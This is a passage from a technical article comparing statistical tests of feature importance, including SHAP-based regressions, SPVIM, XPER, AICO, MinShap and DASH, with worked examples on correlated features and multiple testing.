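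The weights favour very small and very large subsets, so the same subsets are drawn repeatedly and the analyst has to train far fewer models than there are draws.

The confidence intervals combine the error from having a limited number of rows with the error from sampling subsets. They don't need the correction terms that Whitehouse and colleagues use for mean absolute SHAP, because a small error in a nearly optimal model hardly changes its score.

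Testing for zero importance is harder, because the usual standard error is not valid when the true importance is zero, as with mean absolute SHAP. Williamson and Feng therefore split the data. They estimate the feature's importance plus the score of a model with no features on one part, and only the score of the model with no features on the other. They then test whether the difference is larger than δ, a threshold the analyst chooses, against the null hypothesis that the feature's importance is between 0 and δ.

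The simulation study used 1,000 datasets for each of several sizes between 500 and 4,000 rows. Of the 200 features, three affected the outcome, four were only correlated with those three, and 193 were noise. The test kept the false positive rate at its intended level for the one noise feature tested, and it nearly always detected the three real features. It had little power to detect the four correlated features, whose true importance was at most 0.04. The importance estimates also matched the true ranking better than mean absolute SHAP did.

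Williamson and Feng then predicted deaths among 4,000 intensive-care patients from 37 features, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. They compared the feature rankings from the trees and the networks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP. SHAP rankings can legitimately differ, since two models may use the features differently.

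### XPER

Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, in *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”*, describe a method called XPER that also masks the features of a fixed model. SAGE averages the predictions over the hidden features and then computes the loss. XPER computes the performance score for each combination of values and then averages the scores:

v(S) = average score when the features outside S come from unrelated rows

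With no features known, this is the score the model would get if every feature were unrelated to the outcome. For the AUC, this benchmark is 0.5, the result of random guessing. For R-squared it is negative, because the model still makes varied predictions that have nothing to do with the outcome. In a simulated linear model with three features, the decomposition was

0.763 = −0.739 + 0.965 + 0.420 + 0.116

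where the first number is the model's R-squared, the second is the benchmark, and the other three are the features' contributions.

The benchmark affects what the scores mean. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's XPER value for R-squared is twice the covariance between its SHAP values and the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance. XPER therefore can't distinguish C from D in the four-feature example, where both get 0.016, and Loecher's covariance score for random forests has the same limitation. The harm that B and C do to the predictions is counted in the benchmark of −0.218 instead of in their own scores, and the benchmark is lower when the model's slopes are steeper.

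XPER also works for other measures of performance, such as a lender's profit, and it can explain how well the model did on a single row. In the three-feature simulation, one row had an unusually high outcome, but its second feature was below average and pulled the prediction down. That feature's contribution for the row was −0.03.

### A sign test on masked rows

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, drop the Shapley formula and test features directly. AICO stands for "Add-In COvariates" and works as follows:

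1. Train a model and set aside test rows.
2. In each test row, replace the feature with a reference value. For a continuous feature, this is the training mean. For a categorical feature, it is the most common value other than the row's own.
3. Subtract the model's original loss for the row from its loss with the replaced value. The result is the feature effect, which is positive if the feature helped.
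4. Count the rows with a positive effect, and compare the count with the number of heads in fair coin tosses.

The null hypothesis is that the median feature effect is zero or less. If the median is exactly zero, each row has a 50% chance of a positive effect, so the number of positive effects follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses, for any number of rows. The p-values are therefore exact and don't rely on the large-sample approximations that most tests use. The test assumes that rows are independent and ties are negligible.

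Suppose masking A in the four-feature model increases the error in 61 of 100 test rows. The chance of 61 or more heads in 100 fair tosses is 0.018 (half the two-sided p-value in the earlier coin example), so A is significant at the 5% level.

A typical sample would give only 58 positive effects, a borderline result. The chance of 59 or more heads is 0.044 and the chance of 58 or more is 0.067, so no fixed cut-off gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%. AICO rejects the null hypothesis for 59 or more, and for exactly 58 it rejects at random about 26% of the time. An analyst who doesn't want to leave the decision to chance can report the p-value as a range, here 0.044 to 0.067.

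With many rows, masking a feature would increase the error in 58.4% of rows for A, 47.6% for B, 48.4% for C and 51.6% for D. AICO puts all four features on the correct side of 50%, including C. But it would need about 6,400 rows to detect D with 80% power, while a Shapley regression that tests D's coefficient against 0.5 would need about 2,500. AICO's sign test has less power because it ignores the size of each effect.

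### AICO against other tests

Giesecke and colleagues compared AICO with three other tests, LOCO, HRT and CPT, on 1,000 simulated datasets. LOCO retrains the model without the feature and compares the two models' errors. HRT and CPT replace the feature with simulated values that fit the row's other features. In the simulations, twelve features affected the outcome and seven were noise. The researchers trained neural networks on 10,000 rows and tested the features on 5,000.

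| Test | Real features detected | Noise features rejected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 100% | 1.7% |
| HRT | 100% | 5.1% |
| CPT | 100% | 6.4% |
| LOCO | 100% | 10.3% |

All four tests found every real feature, so this experiment can't show which has the most power. A valid test at the 5% level can reject about 5% of noise features, so AICO's lower rejection rate doesn't show that HRT is faulty. AICO rejects fewer because it tests a different null hypothesis. An overfitted noise feature usually makes predictions slightly worse, so its median effect is below zero and AICO rarely rejects.

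AICO can also correctly reject its own null hypothesis for a feature that does not itself affect the outcome, if the model has learned to predict better by using that feature as a proxy for one that does.

In a smaller comparison with ten datasets, Giesecke and colleagues included two knockoff methods, which add artificial copies of the features. AICO selected none of the 70 noise features, while one knockoff method selected 8 and the other selected 21. AICO was more than a thousand times faster than HRT and four times faster than permutation importance, not counting the time to train the original model.

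### Costs and replies

Williamson and Feng took two hours to train models on 119 subsets of the intensive-care features. The fast SHAP method for trees took a few minutes, and the general-purpose KernelSHAP took about 20 hours. Refitting can also introduce new errors. Hué and colleagues warn that leaving a feature out of a regression can bias the other coefficients. Giesecke and colleagues suggest that LOCO flags so many noise features because two separately trained networks differ slightly by chance. But masking can't replace refitting for questions about the outcome, because masking only measures what the existing model has learned.

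A weakness of masking is that the result depends on the replacement value. If the flag that is "yes" for 1% of rows has true and fitted slopes of 10, it reduces the average squared error by 0.99, as much as A does. If we mask it with its mean of 0.01, the error increases in only about 51.5% of rows. If we swap "yes" and "no", as AICO does by default, the error increases in more than 99% of rows. The second result is easy to detect, but it comes mostly from assigning the flag to people who don't have it.

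Replacement values can also create unrealistic rows. In 2,000 larger simulations, AICO wrongly found two correlated noise features significant about 6% of the time at the 5% level, and the other five noise features almost never. Giesecke and colleagues then replaced each continuous feature with its expected value given the other features, and averaged three networks instead of using one. With these changes, AICO made only one false rejection for the two correlated features combined across the 2,000 simulations.

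A feature's measured effect also depends on the choice of loss. A feature that changes a predicted risk from 60% to 90% can improve cross-entropy without improving classification accuracy, because the yes-or-no decision stays the same. Giesecke and colleagues found that AICO's rankings were the same under squared and absolute error in their regression example. They recommend using the training loss by default, or a measure such as financial loss if that is what the user cares about.

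Overall accuracy scores don't explain single predictions, which is a serious drawback for a rejected loan applicant. XPER and AICO give a value for each row, but they need that row's outcome, and a lender can't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Ordinary SHAP values don't require the outcome. Williamson and Feng consider valid statistical inference about feature importance for a single person difficult, if not impossible.

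AICO's median can also miss a feature that matters a lot in a few rows. Suppose a fraud model uses the size of a payment only when it is above a limit that 2% of payments reach. Masking the size with its mean doesn't change the predictions for the other 98%, so at most 2% of the effects are positive and the feature can't pass the test, however much fraud it helps to catch.

Giesecke and colleagues used AICO to test a model of credit-card default on 7,500 cardholders in Taiwan. Past repayment status, marital status, sex and age were significant at the 1% level, but the amounts of recent payments were not. For most cardholders, masking the latest payment amount slightly improved the prediction, though knowing that amount could still improve predictions substantially for a minority.

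Giesecke and colleagues prefer the median because a few extreme rows can't distort it. Analysts who suspect that a feature matters only for some people can run the test on that group, provided they choose the group without looking at the test results. They can also test the mean effect with a t-test, which accounts for large effects in a few rows, but its p-values aren't exact.

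## What correlated features do to rankings and tests

The features in the four-feature model are independent, so an analyst can judge each one without considering the others. But real datasets often contain several measurements of nearly the same thing, such as a tumour's perimeter and its area. Many models then predict about equally well while relying on different features, and researchers disagree about which features should get the credit.

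### Two nearly identical features

Suppose an outcome follows this rule:

outcome = 1.0·E + 0·F + noise

E and F are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 2. F on its own predicts the outcome almost as well as E does, so it isn't a noise feature, but it adds nothing once E is known.

One linear model uses only E, with a slope of 1. A second uses only F, with a slope of 1, and a third uses both, with slopes of 0.5. Their average squared errors on new rows are 4.00, 4.10 and 4.03. Even the largest of these differences, 0.10, would typically reach two standard errors only with about 650 held-out rows.

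Marginal SHAP depends only on each feature's own slope. Under conditional SHAP, if the slopes are a for E and b for F, the SHAP value of E is

φ_E = a·E + (0.95/2) × (b·E − a·F)

and swapping the roles of E and F gives the formula for F. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP values.

| Model uses | Marginal, E | Marginal, F | Conditional, E | Conditional, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only E | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
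| Only F | 0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Both equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Marginal SHAP shows which column the model uses. Conditional SHAP gives the two features similar scores whichever column the model uses, because they contain mostly the same information. Neither version can show that E is the feature that drives the outcome.

A Shapley regression can't show it either. For the model that uses only F, the regression gives F a coefficient of 0.95, which is highly significant with 1,000 rows. F's SHAP values rise and fall with the outcome only because F follows E.

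### Objections to both value functions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

Kumar and colleagues object to marginal SHAP because it uses artificial rows, such as one that combines E = 2 with F = −2. A flexible model has learned nothing about such rows, yet its predictions for them affect the SHAP values. In their example, one column of a table is the product of two others, and almost every artificial row breaks that rule. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

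Even without strange predictions, marginal SHAP can depend on how the model is written. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take two features that record the same quantity in different units, so that x₁ is always 2x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ make identical predictions on every real row. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both predict 21. If both features have mean zero, marginal SHAP assigns 20 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ in the first model, but 2 to x₁ and 19 to x₂ in the second.

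Conditional SHAP avoids that problem but can credit a feature the model ignores, as it does with F in the top row of the table. The credit also depends on which columns the analyst includes. In the heart-attack example, conditional SHAP gave the older smoker 8 points for smoking and 2 for age. Suppose we add a column for buying cigarettes that always matches the smoking column. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, smoking and its copy now get 4.33 points each and age drops to 1.33, though the model's predictions are unchanged. Age drops because it raises the prediction only when it is added first, which happens in a third of the orders with three features and half with two. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason alone.

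Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate. With sparse data, it can give credit even to a feature that the model ignores and that is independent of the other features. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model predicts 10x₂ and ignores x₁, which is independent of x₂. Only one of the 100 rows has x₁ = 5, and the model predicts 10 for that row. If the analyst estimates the conditional average from the rows with x₁ = 5, the average is just that row's prediction, so x₁ appears to determine the prediction and gets 5 of the 10 points.

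Defenders of each version have replies, and Kumar and colleagues report several of them. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use, and see it as an advantage of marginal SHAP that such a feature always gets zero. Adler and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, value indirect credit because it can expose discrimination through correlated features. Zhao and colleagues prefer conditional SHAP for scientific discovery, where the way the model is written shouldn't matter.

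Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If buying cigarettes is purely a result of smoking, its score is then zero and the other scores return to what they were. The analyst must know beforehand which feature is the cause, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Retraining can also reverse the order of correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties that a feature ranking might have:

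- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof is short. The model that uses only E scores E above F, and the model that uses only F scores F above E. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose it's E. If the ranking is stable, it also puts E first for the model that uses only F, so it isn't faithful to that model. Starting with F leads to the same contradiction. They also checked the proof by computer.

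The theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The proof doesn't use correlation and works for any two features that two models rank differently. The theorem doesn't determine how often retraining reverses the order of a pair, which is what matters in practice.

Caraker and colleagues show that if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats all columns alike, each is equally likely to rank above the other. Only E affects the outcome, so E and F are not interchangeable. An ordinary linear regression on both would give F the larger slope in about 29% of samples with 50 training rows, but in fewer than 1% with 1,000 rows.

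In their own data, too, how often rankings reversed depended on the size of the gap. In a breast cancer dataset, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but reversed only 2% of the time, because one feature clearly mattered more. A set of 32,581 loans contained three correlated pairs, none of them unstable.

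Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional SHAP doesn't help when the features have equal effects. The table of SHAP values for E and F supports a similar point, since the order under conditional SHAP still reverses between the model that uses only E and the one that uses only F, though the gap is much smaller. Their experiments are weaker support because they used the software's "interventional" mode, which is marginal SHAP, and they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly implement the conditional version. The results also conflict. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

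### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common such reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%). By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

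This criterion is easy to meet because one reversal between two features near the bottom of the ranking is enough, and a dataset with more features has more pairs that could reverse. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that.

They call 68% a conservative lower bound, since 20 models would detect a pair with a true reversal rate of 10% only about 32% of the time. (Elsewhere they put this figure at 60%.) But errors in the other direction are also likely. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with 20 such pairs would be labelled unstable about 79% of the time if the pairs were independent. Still, the survey suggests that anyone reading a SHAP ranking of many correlated features should retrain the model a few times before trusting the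 order of closely ranked features.

### An ensemble that reports ties

Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows:

1. Train M models with different random seeds. They recommend at least 25.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP in every model, and average over the models.
3. For each pair of features, divide the average difference in score by its standard error over the M models.
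4. If the result is below 1.96, report the two features as tied.

In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the reversal rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the breast cancer pair, the rate fell only from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25. It fell to zero for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so those averages probably all contained the same ones. According to the paper's formula, separating that pair takes about 120 models.

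A tie in step 4 means M models were too few to separate the features, not that the features are equally important. Retraining with new seeds adds no new data. An ordinary linear regression has no random seed, so all 25 versions of the four-feature model would be identical, and DASH would rank the noise feature B above D with high confidence.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, change the Shapley formula itself so that redundant features score zero. Like SPVIM, their method measures how much a feature improves the accuracy of refitted models as features join one at a time, but it takes the smallest improvement over all orders instead of the average:

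MinShap score of j = minimum over orders of [ V(features before j, plus j) − V(features before j) ]

Here V is the predictive score of a model that uses only those features.

Their example is a chain in which x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃, and only x₃ affects the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise with variance 1. The table shows how much each feature reduces the squared error in each order.

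| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Under this hypothesis, the feature contributes zero when it is added last, so its minimum contribution is also zero. The converse requires an assumption that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which says that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set.

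This assumption can fail. Suppose a thermometer reading is the true temperature plus heat from a nearby vent, and the table contains the reading and the vent's heat but not the true temperature. The vent's heat alone doesn't help predict how many bicycles people rent, but together with the reading it reveals the true temperature and improves the forecast. The MinShap score of the vent's heat is zero, so the test would miss it. This kind of failure reduces power but doesn't create false positives.

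### The threshold and the number of orders

MinShap rejects the null hypothesis if the smallest estimated contribution is at least √(−2 ln α) standard errors above zero, where α is the allowed false positive rate. For α = 0.05, this threshold is 2.45, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. The guarantee on the false positive rate depends on the standard error being reliable when the true contribution is zero. Williamson and Feng split their data to avoid an unreliable standard error in that case.

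The analyst samples K random orders instead of trying them all. If a feature is redundant given b others, a random order puts it after all of them with probability 1/(b + 1). The chance that at least one of K orders does so is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/(b + 1))^K

With b = 8, this is about 61% for 8 orders, 85% for 16 and 99.7% for 50. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that K should grow in proportion to the number of features that matter, not the total number.

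More orders also give a real feature more chances to fail. If a feature clears the threshold 99% of the time in any one order, and the orders are independent, it clears all 50 only about 61% of the time. The orders share the same data, so the true loss of power is probably smaller. Zheng and Raskutti also offer versions that require a feature to pass in most of the orders instead of all.

The main simulations used 3,000 rows, 20 features and 50 orders, with four kinds of relation between features and outcome. MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO, the lasso (a linear regression that sets weak slopes to zero) and GCM, which removes what the other features can predict from both the feature and the outcome, then tests whether the remainders vary together. LOCO selected too many features and GCM too few. MinShap's selections also varied less between simulated datasets than those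 of LOCO and GCM. LOCO matched MinShap in three of the four settings when run on many random halves of the data, but this took much longer.

With small samples, LOCO and GCM did better because MinShap missed many relevant features. MinShap also became less accurate as the number of relevant features grew. On Californian house prices, MinShap with random forests typically kept only income, latitude and longitude of the eight features, and the squared error on test data was 0.346. GCM kept seven features and had an error of 0.316, so MinShap probably dropped some useful features. With boosted trees the gap was much smaller, 0.328 against 0.326.

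### Significance for a redundant feature

In the example with E and F, the Shapley average and the minimum lead to different conclusions about F. The table gives the percentage of the outcome's variance that each feature explains. The last column shows the case where F is an exact copy of E.

| | E | F | Either of two exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 20.0 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Added to the other (the MinShap score) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
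| Shapley average (SPVIM) | 11.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

With enough data, a test of SPVIM should find F significant and a test of conditional independence should not, and both results would be correct. A hospital deciding which of two blood tests to stop paying for needs the conditional result. A biologist looking for anything that carries information about a disease may want to keep F, especially if E is expensive to measure.

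The conditional test is also less likely to detect E when F is in the table, because E's contribution falls from 20% to 2%. Detecting E in an ordinary regression then takes about ten times as many rows as it would without F.

When two features are exact copies, the conditional null hypothesis is true for both, so a simple significance filter would discard both, as in a Shapley regression. Zheng and Raskutti assume that only one smallest set of features predicts as well as the full table. Exact copies violate that assumption because the set could include either one. Because shap-select removes features one at a time, it would keep one copy, but the choice between them is arbitrary.

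### Testing features as a group

An analyst can avoid losing both features by testing them together. The null hypothesis is that the group adds nothing to the features outside it. With 50 rows, an ordinary regression test of E and F together would detect them in almost nine samples out of ten, while a test of E alone would detect it in fewer than one in five. LOCO can also test a group by retraining the model without it, and AICO can do so by masking all of its features at once.

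Grouping also solves the problem of the duplicated smoking column. If smoking and its copy count as one player in the Shapley formula, the group gets 8 points and age gets 2, as before. Van de Wiel and colleagues grouped genes this way in their study of colorectal cancer.

For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total score and describing its members as interchangeable. To compute that total, the analyst should add the SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values, because large slopes with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a regression gives E a slope of 2 and F a slope of −1, which is quite possible with 50 rows. Their mean absolute marginal SHAP values are 1.60 and 0.80, for a total of about 2.39. Adding within each row first gives only 0.87, because E and F nearly always move together and their effects on the prediction mostly offset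 each other. The row sums can also serve as a single column in a Shapley regression.

The groups should come from the correlations among the features or from subject knowledge, not from the test results. As with the genes, a significant result doesn't show which member of a group matters. E and F would pass together even though F has no effect of its own.

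## Which question each p-value answers

Two tests can disagree about F and both be correct, because their null hypotheses differ. This can happen even when the features are independent, as they are in the four-feature example. There, C passes a Shapley regression and a test based on refitting but fails a masking test, and all three results are correct.

### The null hypotheses side by side

| Tests | Null hypothesis | What varies by chance | Uses the outcome? | Retrains the model? |
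|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank tests | A lower-ranked feature has a true SHAP value at least as large | Feature sets, or explained rows for an average | No | No |
| SHAP-XRT | With certain other features known, fixing this one doesn't change the model's predictions for this case | Values of the unknown features | No | No |
| Tests between neighbours in a ranking (CLE-SH) | The two features have equally large absolute SHAP values | Explained rows | No | No |
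| Tests of the true SHAP values | SHAP values computed from the true relation are zero | Rows and their outcomes | Yes | No |
| Shuffled outcomes (shapicant) | The outcome is unrelated to all the features | Order of the outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Added noise (BorutaShap, Powershap) | The feature scores no higher than artificial noise | Noise values, and in Powershap also training sets | In training only | Yes |
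| Shapley regression | Higher SHAP values don't go with higher outcomes | Held-out rows | Yes | No |
| Masking (AICO) | Masking the feature increases the model's error in at most half of rows | Held-out rows | Yes | No |
| Average gain from refitting (SPVIM) | The feature adds no accuracy, averaged over all sets of other features | Rows and feature sets | Yes | Yes |
| Gain over all other features (LOCO, MinShap) | The feature adds no accuracy once all the others are known | Held-out rows, and in MinShap also orders of features | Yes | Yes |

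Each p-value accounts only for the randomness listed in the third column. For example, adding held-out rows makes a Shapley regression more precise, but it doesn't show how the SHAP values would change if we retrained the model.

### Three verdicts on feature C

The next table shows which of the four features a test should find significant given enough rows of data. Every line uses the model with slopes of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, except the last, which compares the best possible models with and without the feature.

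| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the model (SHAP-XRT, in either direction) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley regression | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Masking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Refitting with unlimited training data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

C passes the Shapley regression once there are enough held-out rows. That is the correct result, because C raises the outcome and the model has the direction right.

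C fails the masking test, which is correct too, because the model's slope for C is so steep that it makes predictions worse.

Refitting the model gives C a new slope. With unlimited data, that slope would be the true 0.1, and leaving C out would raise the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01. So C improves predictions when the model gives it the correct slope.

The masking and refitting results are exactly consistent. Masking a feature changes the error by θ² − (θ − β)², where θ is the true slope and β is the fitted one. θ² is how much the feature reduces the best possible model's error, and (θ − β)² is the error this model adds by getting the slope wrong. For C, the change is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so masking it lowers the error.

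Two tests can also disagree because one has less power. A Shapley regression needs about 2,500 held-out rows to detect C with 80% power. The refitting test, a t-test on the squared errors of the best possible models with and without C, needs about 9,900. With 5,000 rows, the regression would nearly always detect C and the refitting test would miss it almost half the time, even though both null hypotheses are false.

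### This model, this method or the true relation

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three kinds of importance an analyst might want to know about. Model importance concerns one trained model. Learner importance is an average over the models a training method would produce from samples of a given size. Population importance concerns the true relation between the features and the outcome.

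For the four-feature example, we can work out all three. Each number is the increase in squared error from removing the feature.

| Feature | This model | Linear regression on 50 rows, on average | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.99 | +0.99 | +1.00 |
| B | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| D | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.04 |

D helps this model, which happened to learn D's slope exactly. But a typical regression trained on 50 rows gets that slope wrong by enough that it would predict better without D. On average, including D starts to improve predictions at about 100 training rows, and including C at about 400.

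We can't always tell from a test's name which column it belongs to. If we retrain the four-feature model without C on the same 50 rows, and the features are uncorrelated in those rows, the other slopes don't change, so LOCO gives −0.08, the same as masking. With unlimited training data, LOCO gives +0.01. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) defines LOCO importance given the training data, as in the first case.

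Their method also shows that LOCO doesn't always require retraining. They train many small models on random subsets of rows and features, and average the predictions. They leave out a feature by averaging only the models that never used it, and get a fair error for a row by averaging only the models that weren't trained on it. The result describes how important the feature is to that particular ensemble.

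### Which associations a test can reveal

Researchers often want to learn the true relation between features and an outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of association for this purpose. A doctor might want to know whether a biomarker predicts a disease on its own, whether it adds anything to all the other biomarkers, or whether a particular few of the others could replace it. No importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

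F is useful on its own but adds nothing to E. A feature can also be useless on its own but improve predictions when combined with another. For example, if the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly.

Averages over all sets of features are harder to interpret. Ewald and colleagues prove that, for the best possible model, a non-zero conditional SAGE value means the feature is informative given at least one set of other features. The value doesn't identify the set, which could be empty.

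The difference was large in the colorectal cancer study by van de Wiel and colleagues. Their model had a C-index of 0.754 on 169 test patients. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. Retraining the model without genetic information lowered the score by only 0.023, but the genes' Shapley share of the score was 0.130. The drop was small because tumour stage overlaps with the genetic information and makes up for most of its absence.

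Scores based on the outcome can also misrepresent a feature's true relation to it. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features were nearly identical and had no connection to the outcome. A linear model with interactions nevertheless learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which almost cancels on unshuffled rows. Shuffling x₁ breaks their match, and this term alone then adds about 0.26 to the original squared error of 0.01. Permutation importance therefore rated both features as relevant. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) also warns that tests based on permutation importance produce too many false positives when features are highly correlated.

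Ewald and colleagues leave out mean absolute SHAP because its definition doesn't use the true outcomes. They suggest that an ordinary independence test may be more suitable than any importance score for testing whether a single feature is associated with the outcome.

### Explained rows are not training runs

Explaining many rows with one model doesn't show how much SHAP scores would vary between trained models, though it's commonly treated as if it did. With 1,000 explained rows, B's mean absolute SHAP has a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.25, which is right for the existing model. But if we trained the model on another 50 rows, B's score could easily be anywhere between 0 and 0.47, so the interval is far too narrow to describe variation from the training process.

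The package by Kim and colleagues uses only the SHAP values of one trained model, so its p-values don't measure how much a retrained model would differ. Van de Wiel and colleagues state the same limit for their own tests, which use outcomes but treat the trained model as fixed.

This limit matters even with a lot of data. Giesecke and colleagues repeated an experiment ten times, each time with a million training rows, and the networks explained more than 99% of the variation in the outcome. The SHAP rankings still changed considerably between runs, and two ways of estimating SHAP values gave inconsistent rankings.

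Retraining on different parts of the same data helps, but the training sets overlap, so the results aren't independent either. *xplainfi* offers a correction for this by Nadeau and Bengio. With K random splits, the usual variance of the average is s²/K, where s² is the variance between splits. The correction replaces it with

s² × (1/K + test rows / training rows)

Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 25 splits with 90% of the rows for training. The corrected standard error is then almost twice the uncorrected one. With 1,000 splits, the corrected error would be more than ten times the uncorrected one, because the uncorrected error keeps shrinking as the analyst adds splits, even though the splits add no new data.

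### Choosing and testing on the same outcomes

Suppose a table has 100 noise features. An analyst keeps the ten that best match the held-out outcomes and then tests those ten on the same rows. About five of the ten will have p-values below 0.05, because about five of the original 100 would, and choosing the best matches keeps those five.

Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP on the held-out rows is much safer, because the ranking doesn't use those rows' outcomes. The analyst can keep the top ten features and run a Shapley regression on the same rows, correcting for ten tests. But if the analyst used the held-out outcomes to choose the model's settings or decide when to stop training, the rows no longer count as held out.

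Testing on the training rows is worse, because even with a simple linear regression, the one-sided Shapley test would call 10% of noise features significant instead of 5%. The slope's sign was fitted to those same rows, so a chance correlation in either direction counts as alignment.

### Correcting for many features

Burk and colleagues recommend choosing the correction to suit the study's purpose. In a study meant to confirm a finding, the analyst should limit the chance of even one false positive, for instance with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of 100 p-values with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In exploratory work, the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction is often enough.

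That correction assumes that the p-values are independent or related in certain ways, an assumption that correlated features can violate. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but its threshold is stricter. For 100 tests, it is stricter by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

Comparing ranks can require many tests, since 30 features form 435 pairs. Goldwasser and Hooker criticise earlier methods that correct for every pair and lose most of their statistical power. Their own procedure avoids this by stopping at the first non-significant result. Its overall guarantee no longer holds if the user tests every rank at once.

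An analyst can also create a multiple-testing problem by trying several of the methods in the first table and reporting whichever one is significant. With three independent tests at the 5% level, a noise feature would have a 14% chance of passing at least one.

### Small p-values and small effects

With a million held-out rows, C's coefficient would be 50 standard errors above zero, and the p-value would be too small for most software to display. C would still explain only 0.2% of the variance in the outcome.

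In the cancer study, Van de Wiel and colleagues used real data to test whether each feature's Shapley values were related to patients' outcomes after accounting for the Shapley values of the other features.

| Feature | Share of the C-index | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.00002 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.0000002 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Tumour site (left or right) | 0.002 | 0.76 |

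Tumour stage has a p-value about a hundred times smaller than that of the genes, but a smaller share of the score. Gender is significant and age isn't, although age has twice gender's share. Van de Wiel and colleagues think gender is significant because it has only two values, so its Shapley values vary little. Gender's p-value of 0.045 wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five features tested.

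### Studies that compare the tests

Giesecke and colleagues ran one of the broader comparisons. Besides the regression experiments, they simulated ten datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, twelve real features and seven noise features. They used a million training rows and 500,000 test rows. The table shows their results added up for the 5% level.

| Method | Real features found, out of 120 | Noise features selected, out of 70 |
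|---|---|---|
| AICO | 120 | 4 |
| CPT | 120 | 9 |
| HRT | 108 | 13 |
| LOCO | 120 | 33 |
| Deep knockoffs | 118 | 4 |
| Gaussian knockoffs | 114 | 11 |

For the knockoff methods, the 5% is instead a limit on the share of noise among the selected features. Noise made up 3% of the features the deep version selected and 9% of those the Gaussian version selected.

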